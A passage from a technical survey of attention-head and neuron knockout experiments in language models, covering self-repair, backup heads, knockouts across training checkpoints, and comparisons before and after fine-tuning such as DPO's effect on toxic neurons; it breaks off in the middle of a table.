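where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough.

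The size of this effect depends on what replaces the head's output. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, removing the head enlarged the rest of the residual stream on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Some apparent self-repair is therefore a by-product of the ablation method.

Some of the repair also came from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

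The same paper also reports, as an informal observation, that models don't seem to compensate when previous-token or induction heads are knocked out. If this is right, knockouts of induction heads are easier to interpret than knockouts of name movers, although redundant heads that were already active before the knockout could still hide an induction head's importance.

### Finding the heads that compensate

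Knocking out several heads together can reveal effects that single knockouts miss, but there are too many combinations to test them all. The heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues instead start from a set of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of knocking out each remaining head twice, once with the known set present and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the set is removed.

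With the three name movers as the known set, this ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking heads by single knockouts in the intact model did so 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers and not to damage in general.

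Their method measures effects in logits, so it tests for interaction between heads. In the two-head example, removing a redundant head lowers the logit by 4 whether or not the other head is present, so the method would detect no growth in that effect. Finding this kind of standing redundancy would still require a joint knockout.

Gong and colleagues also checked whether growth predicts repair elsewhere, including in induction. They measured repair by freezing each head after removing the known set. Growth and repair agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, but their mean rank correlation was only 0.12. This is some evidence that the method works beyond name movers, but it doesn't show how much repair induction heads receive.

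### Reaction or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does not require a component that switches on when another fails. They had four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually varied the signal in these core neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units, mostly single neurons, supported the correct verdict.

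They describe the strength of the core signal by a number $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the core neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda=-1$ it has the value from a matching statement of opposite truth, and at $\lambda=0$ it is halfway between. A unit that switched on only when the signal was lost would contribute a constant amount at first and then jump. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line,

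$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of these, so their support for the verdict grew steadily as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call such units counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well ($R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91). In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

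Zeroing a neuron can also overshoot, or even strengthen the signal it was meant to remove. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement moves it well past the value for "false", to $\lambda=-2$. Setting it to zero on the false statement moves it further from the value for "true", to $\lambda=2$, which strengthens the signal.

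The evidence for a switch is now weaker, at least on this task. But Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth, so the share of counterweights may not be typical. They also acknowledge that other smooth curves could fit. Self-repair still differs from standing redundancy in their account, because a counterweight's output, unlike a redundant head's, depends on the missing signal. Their account also implies that training need only have produced components that oppose one another during normal operation, not a mechanism specifically for compensating for damage.

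### Does redundancy come from dropout?

Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout produced GPT-2's backup heads. This is plausible, since a model trained under many small knockouts might well learn to withstand larger ones. But ordinary dropout switches off individual units. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) introduced a variant that removes whole heads, which would be closer to the knockouts in these experiments.

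Self-repair does not require dropout. The Chinchilla-type model was trained without dropout of any kind, including variants that skip whole layers, and it still restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the dropout hypothesis, which is right if the hypothesis is that self-repair requires dropout. But dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2, and the result provides little evidence about standing redundancy, which dropout might encourage separately.

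Comparing the two models can't show how much dropout contributes, because they also differ in size, training data and architecture, and the researchers removed single heads from one and whole layers from the other. A direct test would train pairs of models that differ only in dropout and apply the same knockouts to both. None of the studies discussed here did this.

A comparison across model families suggests, if anything, that dropout goes with less compensation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, which the researchers tentatively connect with their use of dropout. But the families differ in other ways too, and this cancellation happens without any knockout. GPT-2 small has backup heads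 but lacks this cancellation, so the two phenomena need not share a cause.

Patrawala and colleagues show that training produces the cancellation. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, it was absent after 5% of training, began to appear by 21%, and then strengthened. These results don't establish why it arose.

It is still unclear why training makes models robust to knockouts, which don't occur in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor robustness much as dropout does. Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that each layer improves the current guess at the next token, so a later head does a task if an earlier one has not done it. The LayerNorm effect may need no such explanation, because it follows from rescaling the residual stream. Knockouts in a finished model can measure how much each mechanism compensates,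 but the results could be the same whether training favored robustness or produced it as a side effect.

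## Knockouts repeated across training checkpoints

A knockout in a finished model measures an effect only at the end of training. If the developers saved checkpoints, a researcher can run the same knockout on each of them and plot the effect against the number of tokens seen. Heads are easy to match within a single run because layer 5, head 3 keeps its place while its weights change. The curve shows roughly when the model starts and stops depending on a head.

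The curves show the order in which components start to matter, but not the cause, because the experimenter hasn't changed anything about training. If head A starts to matter at 2 billion tokens and head B at 10 billion, B may have depended on A, the two may have formed independently at different speeds, or a third component may have made both possible. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter has to interfere with A during training, for example by clamping it (holding its activations at prescribed values throughout), and see whether B still forms.

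### Reading the curve

If zeroing a head raises the loss more later in training, that doesn't always mean the head has learned more. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed each of the 16 heads of a small transformer before, during and after a transition in its training. Before the transition, zeroing any one head raised the loss by no more than 0.02 nats. During it, zeroing the first-layer head L0H3 raised the loss by 1.41 nats in one version of the task, and zeroing any other first-layer head raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 nats. Afterwards, zeroing any one first-layer head raised it by 3.1 to 3.7 nats.

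Before the transition, the model had little ability to lose, so small effects are weak evidence of what the heads were doing. The researchers suggest that L0H3 was the first head to specialise, because it had the largest effect during the transition. Its effect was only modestly larger than those of the other first-layer heads, though, and the researchers acknowledge that zeroing gives later layers unfamiliar inputs. Zeroing also removes the part of a head's output that is the same for every input. That part can grow during training, so the measured effect could rise even if the head carried no more information about the text than before. Mean ablation avoids this problem if the experimenter computes a new mean at every checkpoint.

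Researchers must also decide which components to follow. If they trace back only the components that matter at the end of training, they will miss any that mattered early and then stopped mattering. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a mild case of this when studying how Pythia models distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They followed the layer that performed best at the final checkpoint. In the smallest model (14 million parameters), this layer's performance dipped between steps 5,000 and 50,000. The curve was smoother when they used the best layer at each checkpoint, so the choice of layer probably caused some of the dip.

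They then looked for heads whose attention to the clarifying word rose along with performance, and found that knocking out these heads impaired the model. But the clarifying word always came right before the ambiguous one, so a head that only attends to the previous token would also have scored well. When they put "kind of" between the two words, the heads in the smallest model performed poorly. The curves for these heads may therefore partly show when the model learned to attend to neighbouring words.

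### Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning

In the founding study of this kind, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and ran more than 50,000 knockouts of single attention heads. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly and induction heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before this window, the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th, and afterwards it was about 0.4 nats easier.

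The knockouts covered only the small models, which have one to six layers and 200 checkpoints each. In the models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the start of the jump to the end of training. This is better evidence than the coincidence in time, because it shows that in-context learning depended on these heads while it was developing.

Knocking out most other heads in these models raised the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the damage made ordinary prediction worse and left more for context to improve, so a higher score doesn't mean that a head had been suppressing in-context learning. The published curves also come from pattern-preserving knockouts, so they can't show when the model began to rely on previous-token heads to direct induction heads' attention.

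For the large models, with up to 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues had 14 or 15 checkpoints each and no knockouts. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
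| They contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

For large models, the alternative Olsson and colleagues find most compelling is that many kinds of cooperation between heads form in the same window and induction heads account for only part of the improvement, which would produce the same timing. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. However, they retrained the small models on a different dataset and saw the same jump.

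To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ mixes the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j^h\leftarrow\sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h,$$

where training sets the number $\alpha^h$. A head can then match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer, so even a one-layer model can form induction heads. One-layer models, which normally never show the jump, now did, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This is stronger evidence of cause than any series of checkpoints, because the researchers changed something that affected training. But the new keys would help any computation that uses the preceding token, so the experiment doesn't isolate induction heads.

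Olsson and colleagues consider their case stronger for the time of the jump than for the end of training. The score stays almost constant after the jump, but the heads that produce it could change.

### Heads that change function

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) provides evidence that heads do change. It compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. To find function-vector heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, inserted this average into prompts with scrambled example answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

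In 12 finished models, mean-ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than mean-ablating induction heads on tasks with ten solved examples in the prompt. Some heads score fairly high on both measures, so a repeat of the experiment excluded any head in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads then did about as little damage as ablating random heads.

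With the loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the ranking was reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from calling two different measures "in-context learning".

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

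Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone, and that some heads stop performing it once a better mechanism is available. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall because their attention is now divided. They favour the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does substantial damage. But that explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. They propose testing it by removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads can form without them.

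Accuracy on the example-based tasks began to rise around the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did. A researcher who used knockouts in the finished model to explain this early rise would credit heads that had not yet taken on their final function. Yin and Steinhardt ran knockouts only on finished models and relied on scores for the checkpoints, so a third mechanism may still have produced the early gains. Repeating their knockouts at checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000 would help settle this.

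### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits at 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their four tasks was choosing between "Mary" and "John". In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 9 in layer 5 was the model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function towards the end of training, as head 0 in layer 11 gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed broadly stable.

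To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads in each role afresh at every checkpoint they tested. For each step of the name circuit, they then calculated

$$\frac{\text{effect of knocking out the heads in that role}}{\text{effect of knocking out every component that could feed that step}}.$$

The ratio was above 70% for the final step, in which name movers and copy-suppression heads act on the prediction, and generally above 50% for the others. It didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. This is good evidence that the division of labour persisted even as different heads took on the roles, although the researchers tested this on only one task.

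Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that these heads are responsible for the ability's emergence, because the heads contribute most to the task and appear with or just before the ability. The evidence supports this well if it means that performance came to depend on these heads as it improved. The researchers also suggest that a limit on how fast the heads can form may explain why larger models don't learn the task any sooner. This is only a suggestion based on timing, since nobody sped up or delayed the heads' formation.

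Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed a grammatical ability in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". No model got even 2% of the sentence pairs right by step 512, but by step 2,000 the median accuracy of the ten seeds was 96.9%. To measure how necessary a set of components $C$ was, the researchers mean-ablated it and calculated

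$$\mathrm{Nec}(C)=\frac{G-G_{C\leftarrow\text{avg}}}{G},$$

where $G$ is the average log-probability advantage of the correct verb form. Dividing by $G$ expresses the damage as a share of the ability the model has at that checkpoint. This makes checkpoints easier to compare than raw effects in nats, provided the model has some ability to begin with.

In Pythia-1B, two heads controlled agreement early in training and a third did so later, while accuracy fell only from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end. The heads involved often changed in the smaller models too, so the change is not specific to one run. Neurons at the subject of the sentence were more stable. In Pythia-1B, 21 neurons were enough to account for at least half of the effect at step 18,000, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end. Some of these neurons began sending their information through a different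 head. A head can therefore drop out of a circuit while much of the processing that supplied it remains in use.

### Attention sinks and the gaps between checkpoints

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads and attention sinks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which has about 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for any one token. An attention sink occurs when a head places most of its attention on the first token regardless of the text. Xu tested eight to ten checkpoints per model on sequences of random tokens in which one token appears twice. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the token after that token's first occurrence was at least 50 times a baseline for other positions.

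Sinks became common much later than induction heads did. OLMo 1B had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but half its heads weren't sinks until 264 billion, 11.5 times as late. In OLMoE the corresponding figures were 20 billion and 419 billion, a factor of 21. These are the first sampled checkpoints at which Xu saw each milestone. The model could have reached it at any point since the previous one, so each date is really an interval:

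| Model | At least three induction heads | At least half of heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens | 80 to 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 10 to 23 billion | 117 to 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | before 20 billion | 104 to 419 billion |

None of the intervals in the first column overlaps the one beside it, so the order is the same in all three models. The factors are much less certain. For OLMo, the factor could be anywhere from 5 to 26. For OLMoE, it is at least 5 and has no upper limit, because the earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contained induction heads.

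Measuring extra checkpoints can considerably change the estimate of when induction heads appear. On Xu's main schedule, Pythia 1B's first induction heads appeared at about 6 billion tokens. But Xu also measured the model at step 1,000, about 2 billion tokens, to calibrate the threshold, and one head already had an induction score of 125, well above the cutoff of 50. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's date of around step 1,000.

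Gaps between checkpoints can also make a gradual change look abrupt. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7.4% to 70.3% between two neighbouring sampled checkpoints. These were 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's total training. Xu calls the change a sharp transition but acknowledges that it could have been sharper or smoother than it appears.

The share of sinks rose more gradually in OLMoE. Xu attributes the difference to architecture, assuming that OLMo and OLMoE had the same training corpus. Even if they did, there was only one run of each model, so the effects of architecture and seed can't be separated.

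### Early heads that no longer matter

Xu also compared the first induction heads in each model with the final ones. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.33 in both Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the cutoff.

The same overlap can result from different histories. OLMo lost no induction heads and ended with three, so its overlap of one third means it started with one and gained two. Pythia and OLMoE lost some of their strongest early heads. In OLMoE, the induction scores of the two strongest heads at the first checkpoint fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Pythia's L7H0 was not an induction head at first but scored 113 by the end.

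These scores measure only where a head attends, and a head can change its attention pattern and still contribute to the task. Xu therefore knocked out the changing heads, both at the checkpoint where induction first appeared and at the end of training. Removing heads in groups matters because the remaining heads can compensate when only one is removed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu's companion paper on the method, gives an example from a small model with 84.3% accuracy. Removing any one of four chosen heads left accuracy between 59.6% and 83.1%, while removing all four lowered it to 15.1%. Removing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 84.7%.

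For the three larger models, Xu measured how often the correct token ranked first on the random sequences. The table gives the change in percentage points after each knockout. The last column gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the effect at the end of training and the effect of knocking out random heads from the same layers. A strongly negative value means the chosen heads mattered more than the random ones.

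| Model | Heads removed | When induction first appeared | End of training | Compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | early induction heads that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia 1B | final induction heads | not given | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE | early induction heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 | below 0 |
| OLMoE | L6H1, now a duplicate-token head | not given | −3.1 | −5.5 |
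| OLMoE | L10H2, now a sink | not given | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 | below 0 |

Removing Pythia's early heads impaired induction when it first appeared. By the end of training, all three heads had become attention sinks, and removing them had no more effect than removing random heads. In OLMoE, removing the early heads as a group still impaired induction, and single-head knockouts suggest that the effect came from L6H1. That head had become a duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and removing it alone still impaired induction. L10H2 had become a sink, and removing it no longer had a clear effect.

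Xu argues that L6H1 had moved to another step of the same circuit. The result for a third OLMoE head, L3H15, supports this. L3H15 was a duplicate-token head throughout training and never counted as an induction head, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

The previous-token mechanism for induction doesn't require a duplicate-token head, but Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of another mechanism that does. In that mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. Xu doesn't trace this mechanism in OLMoE, so the knockouts show that the two duplicate-token heads contribute to the task, but not that they do so in this way.

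By the end of training, the models ranked the correct token first on only 4 to 5% of the sequences, so a 4-point loss removes nearly all of their accuracy. The effect's shrinking from −10.3 to −4.0 points in OLMoE therefore doesn't show that the early heads had become less important relative to what the model could still do. Xu compared each final effect with four to eight random knockouts, because a single random knockout could shift accuracy by several points.

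Pythia's early heads could also have been redundant at the end of training rather than idle, with the final induction heads compensating when the early ones were knocked out. Knocking out both groups together would test this. The early heads became attention sinks, which makes idleness more likely, but a sink can still affect the model through the values it reads from the first token.

### Tracing the wrong heads

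Knocking out heads in a finished model is therefore an unreliable way to find the heads involved when an ability first appeared. In Pythia 1B, the final induction circuit consists of L4H4, L7H0 and L7H1. A researcher who looked only at the finished model would include L7H0, which had not yet become an induction head when Xu first saw the circuit, and would miss three heads that helped produce the ability at that stage. If the researcher then looked for the training text that first gave rise to induction, they would be partly studying the wrong heads.

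It would be better to choose heads at the earliest checkpoint where the model has the ability, knock them out there, and follow them forwards. Xu found that two thirds of the final induction heads had already appeared within the first 0.3 to 2% of training, so an early checkpoint contains much of the final circuit. However, the heads have begun to form before even the earliest suitable checkpoint, so a knockout there can show that the new ability depends on a head, but not whether the ability would have appeared without it. If that head had been missing from the start, training might have built the same function in another head.

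## Knockouts before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, the base model, to a narrower purpose. Each attention head has the same position in the base and fine-tuned models, as it does across checkpoints of a single pretraining run. Researchers can therefore compare the two models by knocking out the same part in both, or by moving activations or weights from one into the other.

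### What each comparison tests

Call the base weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$. The simplest experiment knocks out head $h$ in both models and subtracts one effect from the other:

$$\Delta_M^{\theta_1}(h)-\Delta_M^{\theta_0}(h).$$

A positive difference means that the fine-tuned model depends more on the head. That may be only because it is better at the task, so its performance can drop further.

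In cross-model patching, the researcher runs both models on the same input and replaces a head's output in one with its output in the other. If the base model is the recipient, the effect is

$$M(x;\theta_0,\,O_h\leftarrow O_h^{\theta_1}(x))-M(x;\theta_0).$$

A weight transplant copies the part's parameters instead of its output. Each experiment tests a different counterfactual:

| Experiment | Counterfactual |
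|---|---|
| Same knockout in both models | How much worse would each model do without this part? |
| Fine-tuned activations into the base model | Would the base model show the new behaviour if this part's output changed? |
| Base activations into the fine-tuned model | Would the fine-tuned model lose the new behaviour if this part's output changed back? |
| Fine-tuned weights into the base model | Would the base model show the new behaviour if only this part had its new weights? |

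The second and third experiments can give conflicting results. If fine-tuning changes two parts and either change is enough to produce the new behaviour, patching either part into the base model produces it, but restoring only one of them in the fine-tuned model doesn't remove it.

Patching activations and transplanting weights can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 2, and fine-tuning leaves that weight alone but changes earlier layers so that the input falls from 3 to 1. The neuron's output falls from 6 to 2. Patching the new output into the base model may change its behaviour a great deal, while transplanting the neuron's weights changes nothing. The neuron passes on a change that training made in the earlier layers. Something similar happened in the best-studied dispute about fine-tuning.

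### How preference training lowers toxicity

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred to the other. For a prompt $w$ with preferred continuation $y_+$ and rejected continuation $y_-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid w)}\right),$$

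where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the base model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the frozen copy and the rejected one loses it.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They gave the model 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and scored its continuations with an automated toxicity detector. DPO lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.208.

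Their explanation concerns neurons in the MLPs, not attention heads. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the stream in proportion to that response:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(x\cdot k_i).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the MLP's activation function. To find toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's last-layer activations to recognise toxic comments. They then looked for value vectors that point in the same direction as the classifier's weights. Many of these vectors promote swear words and insults.

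DPO barely changed the model's weights. Almost every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But the toxic neurons responded more weakly after DPO, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the directions that activate them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it.

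They tested this by multiplying the key vectors of the seven most toxic neurons in the DPO model by 10. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. The test confirms that the model can still produce toxic text and that these neurons can elicit it. It doesn't measure how much of the drop in toxicity after DPO came from these neurons responding more weakly, since amplifying a toxic neuron enough could make a model toxic regardless of what had reduced its toxicity.

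Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set out to measure that share in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, using the same two models. They first zeroed toxic neurons in the base model. Zeroing the top 100 lowered toxicity only to 0.403, and zeroing the top 1,000 lowered it less, to 0.436.

GPT-2's activation function returns small negative values for negative inputs, so a toxic neuron can have a negative response. It then subtracts its value vector, which makes the text less toxic, and zeroing the neuron removes that benefit. When Yang and colleagues zeroed only toxic neurons with positive responses, toxicity fell to 0.384 with 100 neurons and 0.320 with 1,000, but zeroing 1,000 also made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text.

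Zeroing these neurons imitates DPO poorly, because DPO weakened them without silencing all of them. Cross-model patching imitates it more closely. Yang and colleagues took every toxic neuron whose positive response fell after DPO and set its activation in the base model to its post-DPO average. They did the same for three other groups of neurons. They call a neuron anti-toxic if its value vector points away from the toxic direction. The last column below divides each fall in toxicity by the 0.245 fall that DPO produced.

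| Neurons set to their post-DPO averages | Toxicity | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 0% |
| A: toxic, response less positive | 0.335 | 48% |
| B: anti-toxic, response less negative | 0.410 | 18% |
| C: toxic, response more negative | 0.413 | 16% |
| D: anti-toxic, response more positive | 0.455 | −1% |
| A and B | 0.239 | 87% |
| A, B and C | 0.193 | 106% |
| All four | 0.114 | 138% |

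The dampened toxic neurons account for about half of the effect by this measure. The effects of the four groups add up to 81% when measured separately but reach 138% when measured together, so these percentages aren't shares of a fixed total.

Yang and colleagues give a lower figure, 31.8%, based on how much each neuron adds to the residual stream along the toxic direction. The neurons that added less in that direction after DPO reduced the total by 48.0 units, and group A supplied 31.8% of that, or about 15.3 units. But the remaining neurons added more than before and cancelled most of the reduction, leaving a net fall of 7.2 units. Group A's contribution was therefore more than twice the net fall, so whether it counts as a minor or a dominant part of the mechanism depends on whether it is compared with the 48.0 or the 7.2.

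A later version of the paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, adds three larger models and estimates that toxic neurons account for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. It counts only neurons whose value vectors have at least one toxic word among their ten nearest tokens, and this narrower set probably explains much of the difference.

The weaker responses of the most toxic neurons don't explain the whole drop in toxicity, however one counts. But some of the dispute is about emphasis. Lee and colleagues already described small changes spread over many neurons, and Yang and colleagues agree that the toxic abilities remain in the model after DPO. The patching experiments undermine the idea that DPO's changes work mainly by switching off a few toxic neurons.

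The case for the alternative, a shift spread over four large groups, is weaker than the 138% suggests. Yang and colleagues sorted neurons into the groups by whether their contribution to toxicity fell after DPO. Patching in all the helpful changes and none of the harmful ones should therefore match or beat DPO. In the later version, patching in only the harmful changes raised GPT-2's toxicity from 0.545 to 0.853 (the baseline differs between versions). The patches also used each neuron's average over all prompts, so they couldn't reproduce responses that depend on the prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used averages to limit computation.

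A cleaner test of necessity would restore the toxic neurons in the DPO model to the activations they had before DPO on each prompt. Multiplying their key vectors by 10 overshoots those activations. When Yang and colleagues repeated that experiment with a factor of only 2, toxicity reached 0.487, higher than in the original model.

The later version also reports an experiment without DPO. The researchers shifted the responses of 55% of the base model's neurons by 1%, each in the direction expected to reduce toxicity. GPT-2's toxicity score fell to 0.203, compared with 0.210 after DPO. An intervention can therefore have nearly the same effect on toxicity as DPO without changing the same neurons in the same way, so matching DPO's effect is not enough to identify its mechanism.

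### Tracking objects in boxes

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared attention heads across LLaMA-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations. Goat-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The researchers made the third, FLoat-7B, by training on Goat's arithmetic data without LoRA.

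Each prompt describes seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q") and then asks what one of them contains. LLaMA answered correctly 66% of the time and Vicuna 67%, but both arithmetic models reached 82%.

In LLaMA, the researchers found a circuit of 72 heads. Some of these work out the position of the right box in the list, others pass that position on, and a group called value fetchers uses it to find the object and copy it to the output. The researchers then mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, in all four models:

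| Model | All heads | LLaMA's 72-head circuit | Goat's 175-head circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 79% |

Random circuits with the same number of heads scored about zero. LLaMA's circuit therefore still worked after fine-tuning, and with Goat's weights it did better than the full LLaMA model. The experiment left all the MLPs in place, so the improvement could come from them as well as from the heads.

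Goat's own circuit shares 54 heads with LLaMA's and has 121 others. Prakash and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning added components. But they began with 90 candidate heads in LLaMA and 200 in Goat, then pruned each set, so Goat's larger starting set may explain some of the difference in circuit size.

The last column raises a bigger doubt, because removing every head outside Goat's circuit increases LLaMA's accuracy from 66% to 77%, even though LLaMA has had no arithmetic training. This gain is about two thirds of the improvement from fine-tuning. The extra heads may already have been useful while other heads interfered with them. Prakash and colleagues suspect that LLaMA has heads that work against the right answer. If so, fine-tuning may have helped partly by weakening them, though the experiment doesn't test this.

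Patching Goat's activations into LLaMA, one group of heads at a time, tested which heads account for Goat's advantage. Patching the value fetchers was enough to bring LLaMA up to Goat's level, and patching the heads that pass on positions also helped considerably. Patching from FLoat gave the same results. The method could have failed, because fine-tuning might have changed how the heads encode information so much that LLaMA's later layers could no longer use it.

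These patches are good evidence that the value fetchers' output carries the improvement, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning improved the value fetchers themselves. These heads come late in the circuit, and what they attend to depends on what earlier heads and MLPs have computed. If fine-tuning had improved only those earlier parts, the value fetchers would still produce better output in Goat, and patching that output into LLaMA would still help. Transplanting only the value fetchers' weights would help distinguish the two possibilities.

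### Heads that appear after training for reasoning

*Thinking Sparks!* makes the stronger claim that training models to reason creates new specialised heads. It compares three training methods. Distillation trains a small model on text written by a larger one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate written solutions, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has it write several answers to each problem and reinforces the more successful ones.

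The researchers used a gradient-based method to estimate which connections matter, kept the strongest, and called a head emergent if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT steadily added emergent heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most remained. GRPO added and removed heads as the reward rose and fell, and few remained at the end.

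"Emergent" here means that a head crossed a threshold, which a small change can cause. The method also used each kind of model's own style of answer as its normal input and the other kind's as the corrupted input, so a head could appear in only one circuit because the prompts differ.

The researchers then zeroed groups of about five to ten heads in two distilled models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two years of AIME, a difficult mathematics contest; on the easier AMC contest; and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

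| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
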